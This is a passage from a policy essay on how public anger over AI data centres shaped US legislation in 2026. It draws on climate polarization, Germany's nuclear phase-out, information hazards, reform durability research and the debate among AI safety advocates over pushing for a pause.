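The bill closest to becoming law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure and direct the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from the costs of supplying data centres with electricity. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). Trump had said he would sign it.

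Public anger about electricity bills probably helped get that clause into the bill, and at least one House Democrat, Jake Auchincloss, gave it as a reason for his vote. But insiders negotiated the law. Senators had introduced the bill in September, before the election, and energy and broadband companies wanted its faster permits. *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Jim McGovern, a senior House Democrat, complained that the bill was a deal between the Senate and energy companies that had skipped the usual hearings.

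House leaders from both parties also supported limits on selling AI chips to China and wanted them in the year-end defence bill. Members had worried about such sales for years, but a spying scandal involving the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gave the proposal new momentum in November.

A law on advanced models will be harder to pass, even with Democrats in charge of Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do better to build on the White House's March framework, which asked Congress to protect children and hold down electricity costs.

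## What public attention does to the content and lifetime of policy

By December 2026, public anger about AI had led to dozens of local rules on data centres in the United States and a clause about electricity costs in a federal bill, but not to a federal law on dangerous models. Public attention can therefore lead to action other than what campaigners most want. It also affects which party supports a law, how well the law fits the risk, and whether the law survives after people lose interest.

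### Acting on the part people can see

Voters press politicians about the parts of a problem they notice. If politicians fix those parts, the pressure may ease before anyone has dealt with the rest. Politicians can make this *substitution* in good faith, since a lower electricity bill is a real benefit and they can take credit for it at the next election.

In September 2026, for example, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that companies were responsible for making AI safe and that he opposed a moratorium. He was speaking the day after Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development. Saunders (2026) points out in *AIPolitics 29* that House leaders had meanwhile scheduled a vote that week on who pays for the power equipment that data centres need.

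Democrats' bills on data centres also deal with what voters can see. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes two. The GRID Savings Act would make data centres that need at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause, and the GRID Act would stop new ones that need at least 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid. Lauren Bridges of the University of Virginia told Edwards she also expected Democrats to seek stronger environmental monitoring and less secrecy about new projects. A company could obey all these rules and still train a dangerous model without testing it.

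In *Voters want relief from rising power bills*, Gioino (2026) describes the Democrats' task as cutting those bills without stalling AI investment. A party with that goal could count cheaper electricity and faster AI development as a success.

It is harder to show that anger about data centres has displaced a law on catastrophic risk. Congress had not passed such a law before the anger began, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as that anger grew. The evidence shows that politicians act first on what voters can see, but not that they would otherwise have acted on less visible problems.

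Some campaigners reply that the anger is building a coalition that will later support rules on AI itself. Shaunna Thomas runs Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC allied with the Democrats, which held focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa in August and September. She told Holzman, in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, that people most opposed data centres built specifically for AI, and that the public sees slowing construction as a way to slow AI. But in the survey TechRadar reported, relatively few opponents gave distrust or dislike of AI as their main reason. Thomas is also trying to persuade Democrats to campaign on the subject, so she has an interest in finding that the opposition is about more than water and noise.

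The evidence that the backlash has hurt the industry is better. On the morning after the election, OpenAI's leaders discussed whether to lower their expectations for computing capacity in 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. The investor Brad Gerstner estimated that 25% to 35% of American construction the following year could be at risk. Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where voters backed critics of data centres, account for more than 40% of planned American capacity.

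If Gerstner is right, local building rules could slow the training of new models more than any existing AI law has. But he made the estimate on a podcast on election night, many approved projects will continue, and companies can build in other countries. A delay would give governments time to write safety rules, but it would not determine which models a company may build.

The backlash also makes the industry's money less frightening to politicians. Leading the Future copied a cryptocurrency super PAC that had tried to punish hostile candidates, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Such an attack is less of a threat if politicians can answer it by naming the donors.

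### When one party takes up the cause

Public attention attracts politicians. If most of them come from one party, supporters of the other may turn against the cause, as Zaller's account of elite cues predicts. In the midterm exit polls, people who called AI a major factor in their vote already leaned towards the Democrats.

A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, also found a gap between the parties before the election. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. A year earlier, Pew had found almost no gap, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI. But the pollsters asked different questions, so the gap may not have opened during that year. Republicans may always have been more willing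 to accept fast development of a technology that worried them.

About eight in ten Americans in the Associated Press poll, including most people in both parties, called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. Campaigners who stress human control should therefore find more agreement across parties than those who stress pollution or the speed of development.

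Not all Republican politicians support the industry either. In July 2026, *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) found that the dispute over data centres did not follow party lines. A month later, *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) described Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida hurrying to join the critics. As long as Republican voters hear both views from their own leaders, they have no single party position to adopt.

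This kind of agreement can disappear, as it did on climate change. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. In 1997 just under half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

In the years between those polls, a Democratic administration negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, fossil-fuel companies and conservative groups campaigned against it, and Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, became the best-known advocate of climate action. Nobody can say precisely how much each contributed, but politicians and organised groups divided before most voters did, as Zaller's account would predict.

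The split made climate policy less stable. In 2022 Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy with no Republican votes. In 2025, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, they ended many of those subsidies early.

A partisan split over AI would probably prevent a law from passing, rather than cause one to be repealed later, because the Democrats cannot pass one alone. But there may be no law either if neither party adopts the issue. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle it better. Campaigners need some politicians to see an advantage in taking up the issue, but if too many of them come from one party, the other will see an advantage in opposing it.

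### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Public fear can also lead governments to restrict a useful technology more than its risk justifies, as critics say happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. Economists have closely studied the costs of another such decision, Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations.

Germany's anti-nuclear movement grew in the 1970s and helped to create the Green Party. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power gradually, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Huge crowds protested in Germany, and Merkel's party faced state elections in which the Greens were a threat. She shut the oldest reactors at once and appointed an ethics commission, which recommended closing the rest within a decade. Parliament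 agreed by a large majority, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly power plant data to estimate what would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The paper estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier version, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) publicised, put the cost at about $12 billion a year, including the cost of 1,100 deaths. The later estimate is lower, so the death figure may also be too high.

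By a rough calculation, the accident risk would have to be well above the historical rate to justify that cost. Suppose a serious accident would cost €500 billion. Spending €3 billion a year to prevent it breaks even if the closures remove a 0.6% annual chance of an accident, and spending €8 billion breaks even at 1.6%. Those chances equal one accident every 60 to 170 years at the closed reactors alone. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Fukushima or Chernobyl. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 700 years.

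The costs of the phase-out therefore appear to exceed its benefits unless an accident would cost several times more than €500 billion. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that biases in how people judge risk played a part. People can tell when and where a meltdown happened, but those who die from coal smoke rarely know that it made them ill.

Defenders have several answers. Some members of the ethics commission thought a possible catastrophe could not be weighed against ordinary costs. Others were willing to compare the risks but still favoured closing the nuclear plants because they thought Germany had safer ways to make electricity. Germany could also have closed its coal plants first, so the deaths were partly the result of a separate decision. The annual cost should fall as wind and solar power replace coal.

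Many people who want strict rules for AI justify them by a small chance of an enormous loss, so they cannot consistently dismiss the same argument when Germans apply it to nuclear reactors. Nuclear engineers can at least estimate the chance of an accident from thousands of reactor-years of operation, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than people.

A national ban on new data centres would have a similar fault to the German policy. It would hold back harmless uses of computing, such as medical research, while existing models continued to run. But it would be easier to check than a precise rule about dangerous capabilities, because buildings are easy to inspect and tests may miss those capabilities. Experts and officials also do not always write precise rules, as complaints about vague wording in the 2026 policy on pathogen research show.

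### When a warning can teach misuse

Publicising a danger can help someone who wants to cause it. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

Nick Bostrom's "Information Hazards" distinguishes several ways that spreading true information can lead to harm, three of which matter most here. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a *data hazard*. The general idea behind a weapon can be an *idea hazard* even without instructions, because a skilled person may work out the details. An *attention hazard* arises when people draw attention to something already public. Someone planning an attack has many possible methods to consider, and experts who discuss society's worst weakness shorten the search.

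Attention hazards are the main difficulty for the public route, which depends on getting millions of people to notice a danger. In at least one documented case, a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda never managed to use a biological weapon, so the warnings drew its interest but did not make it capable of an attack.

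The risk of spreading dangerous information is a reason for specialists and officials to talk privately. A scientist who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous can tell a government agency, or a company that screens DNA orders, without telling the public.

But secrecy can also protect people who deserve scrutiny. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Closed decision-making also excludes doctors, local officials and dissenting scientists who might notice a mistake.

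Bostrom does not argue for general secrecy. He expects research into most risks to do more good than harm, and he notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire because secrecy makes the information look valuable. He also warns that serious researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of being taken for cranks. Public discussion by respected scientists can reduce that fear.

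Campaigners can often publicise a remedy without publicising the method of attack. A voter can support compulsory screening of DNA orders without knowing which sequences are screened for. The biologists who warned about mirror life published at length, but nobody could yet build a mirror bacterium, so governments had years to act before anyone could misuse the idea.

With AI, the hazard is more likely to be competition than terrorism. People who hear that a technology could become powerful enough to end civilisation may decide to build it first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about advanced AI, had got many people in the field interested in building it. Those warnings went mainly to a small technical audience, which suggests that avoiding the general public does not remove the hazard.

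### Why some reforms last

A law that took years to pass can unravel much faster. *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) examined what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) explains that these reforms were meant to benefit the general public and usually lacked the support of powerful interest groups.

Such reforms are vulnerable because few people gain enough from them to organise in their defence. Suppose a safety rule benefits 100 million people by $5 each and costs five companies $50 million each. The public gains $500 million and the companies lose $250 million, so the rule is worthwhile. But nobody will hire a lobbyist to protect $5, while each company can profitably spend millions to get the rule repealed.

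Patashnik and Zelizer describe in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* how ordinary citizens lose interest after a reform passes, just as its opponents gather their resources. They also note that legislators often pass symbolic laws to show support for a popular cause without imposing real burdens on anyone. A law that follows a crisis is also vulnerable because opponents can later say that the crisis is over.

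Initial popularity does little to protect a policy from repeal. In 1988, Congress voted overwhelmingly to expand Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and to charge richer beneficiaries up to $800 extra a year. Opponents falsely claimed that all older people would have to pay the full $800. Support collapsed, even among the poorer people who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

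Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that organised groups matter more to a programme's survival than opinion polls at the time it passes. He cited research showing that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years, or about 34% to 40% over the decade. The chance of termination was only about 1% a year, so most of the programmes affected were changed rather than ended.

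Other evidence suggests that laws last mainly because people stop thinking about them. Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* compared American state policies that narrowly passed in referendums since 1900 with ones that narrowly failed. Chance largely decides such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had passed were in force. So were just under 40% of those that had failed, because they became law later or by another route. Winning therefore made a difference of about 40 percentage points.

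Groff found no evidence that policies created their own support, which conflicts with Patashnik's emphasis on building groups of defenders. He attributes the policies' persistence to a fall in attention to the issue after the vote. Policies that had received more news coverage before the vote were somewhat less durable. This is a problem for the public route, because the attention that wins a vote may also make the policy easier to reopen.

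The two accounts may apply to different kinds of law. A rule that everyone forgets stays in force because repealing it takes effort. AI companies are unlikely to forget a rule that delays their products, so such a rule probably needs organised defenders. Groff measured whether a policy was still in force, which does not show whether officials were enforcing it.

Neither route guarantees such defenders. A public campaign can leave behind groups that watch how officials apply the law, but their members may turn to other issues. An agreement among insiders may last only as long as the companies or officials who made it stay interested.

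Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, recommend asking before a law passes whether it will create supporters. Patashnik and Zelizer find that reforms with widely spread benefits can last when they create paid work for firms that then want to keep it. The FRONTIER Act's audits would create such work for licensed assessors. The danger is that assessors would defend the audit requirement more strongly than the quality of the audits, especially if developers choose and pay them.

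Residents who restrict a data centre have a lasting reason to defend the rule, because they would live next to the building. A law that prevents an AI catastrophe has no such visible beneficiaries. If it works, the catastrophe doesn't happen, and opponents can say the law was never needed.

Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a law made in a crisis can last. The energy shortage after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 delayed it by only a few months. The Greens were in government to defend it, and the electricity companies had spent a decade preparing to close their reactors and did not want to start again. Because a policy can last for reasons like these, its durability is not evidence that it was wise.

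### The dispute among AI safety advocates

Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch argued in 2023 that advocates had neglected public pressure and that it would strengthen elite-led policy. For example, outside evaluators had to worry that a company might refuse them access to its models. She reasoned that if voters and legislators distrusted the company, it would want the evaluators' approval and have to cooperate.

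Elmore took her model from campaigns for farm animals. One organisation can work with a meat company on alternatives to meat while another protests against it, and the protests give the company more reason to work with the first organisation. Many AI safety specialists feared that protests would damage their relationships with officials and companies. Elmore answered that animal campaigners rarely had this fear, and that radicals often made moderates look reasonable.

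Critics worried more about what politicians would learn from protesters than about how protesters behaved. One critic, replying to Harrison's study of technology protests, argued that officials need to understand the danger themselves, because a politician who only wants to calm voters will stop when voters are calm, even if the most dangerous work continues. Company experts could also discredit the whole cause by correcting activists' exaggerations. The critic wanted governments to allow most specialised AI but prevent anyone, anywhere, from building a system that could kill everyone, and doubted that general public anger would produce such a precise rule.

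Harrison replied that this depends on what the public is worried about. He also asked why governments had adopted supposedly harmful rules on nuclear power and genetically modified crops if officials were so good at telling scientists from the loudest activists. His question gives reason to doubt that company experts would easily defeat bad arguments, as the critic expected, but it also supports the critic's fear that governments will adopt bad rules.

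Elmore thought campaigners should show legislators what people want a law to achieve and leave the detailed text to specialists and legislators. She preferred "pause" to "regulate AI" as a demand because it is simple, which leaves politicians less room to substitute something else. That is a reasonable safeguard if voters hold politicians to the demand, but the data-centre votes suggest that many voters will accept a narrower remedy.

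The two sides also disagree about whether delay is valuable in itself. Elmore pointed out that American agencies took an average of 3.4 years to assess the environmental effects of large projects. She thought a similar delay to AI would be a great benefit if dangerous systems were only five years away, though most people consider such delays a drawback. On her view, a blunt rule can be good, but someone who thinks only a few systems are dangerous would say it wastes the benefits of all the others.

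Elmore accepted that a pause could have a serious drawback. If governments limited computing power while researchers kept improving their methods, the first large training run after the pause could produce a sudden jump in capability. She suggested raising the limit gradually, which would require officials to understand the technology and keep adjusting the rule after public attention had faded.

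She considered partisanship the greatest danger of public advocacy. She feared that if Trump called for a pause, his opponents might reject the idea because it was his. To counter this, she proposed a movement with supporters from many political backgrounds. She expected AI to become a partisan issue even if safety advocates stayed silent.

Elmore's argument is strongest where specialists already have a proposal that politicians can adopt when the issue gets public attention, as specialists did on pesticide registration before *Silent Spring*. The critics have their best case where politicians can satisfy voters with an easier measure. In 2023 Harrison thought a pause had too few powerful allies to succeed, and expected protests mainly to raise awareness. By late 2026 Senator Sanders was proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence, but he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had also introduced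 a bill to halt construction of AI data centres, which voters could picture much more easily than superintelligence.
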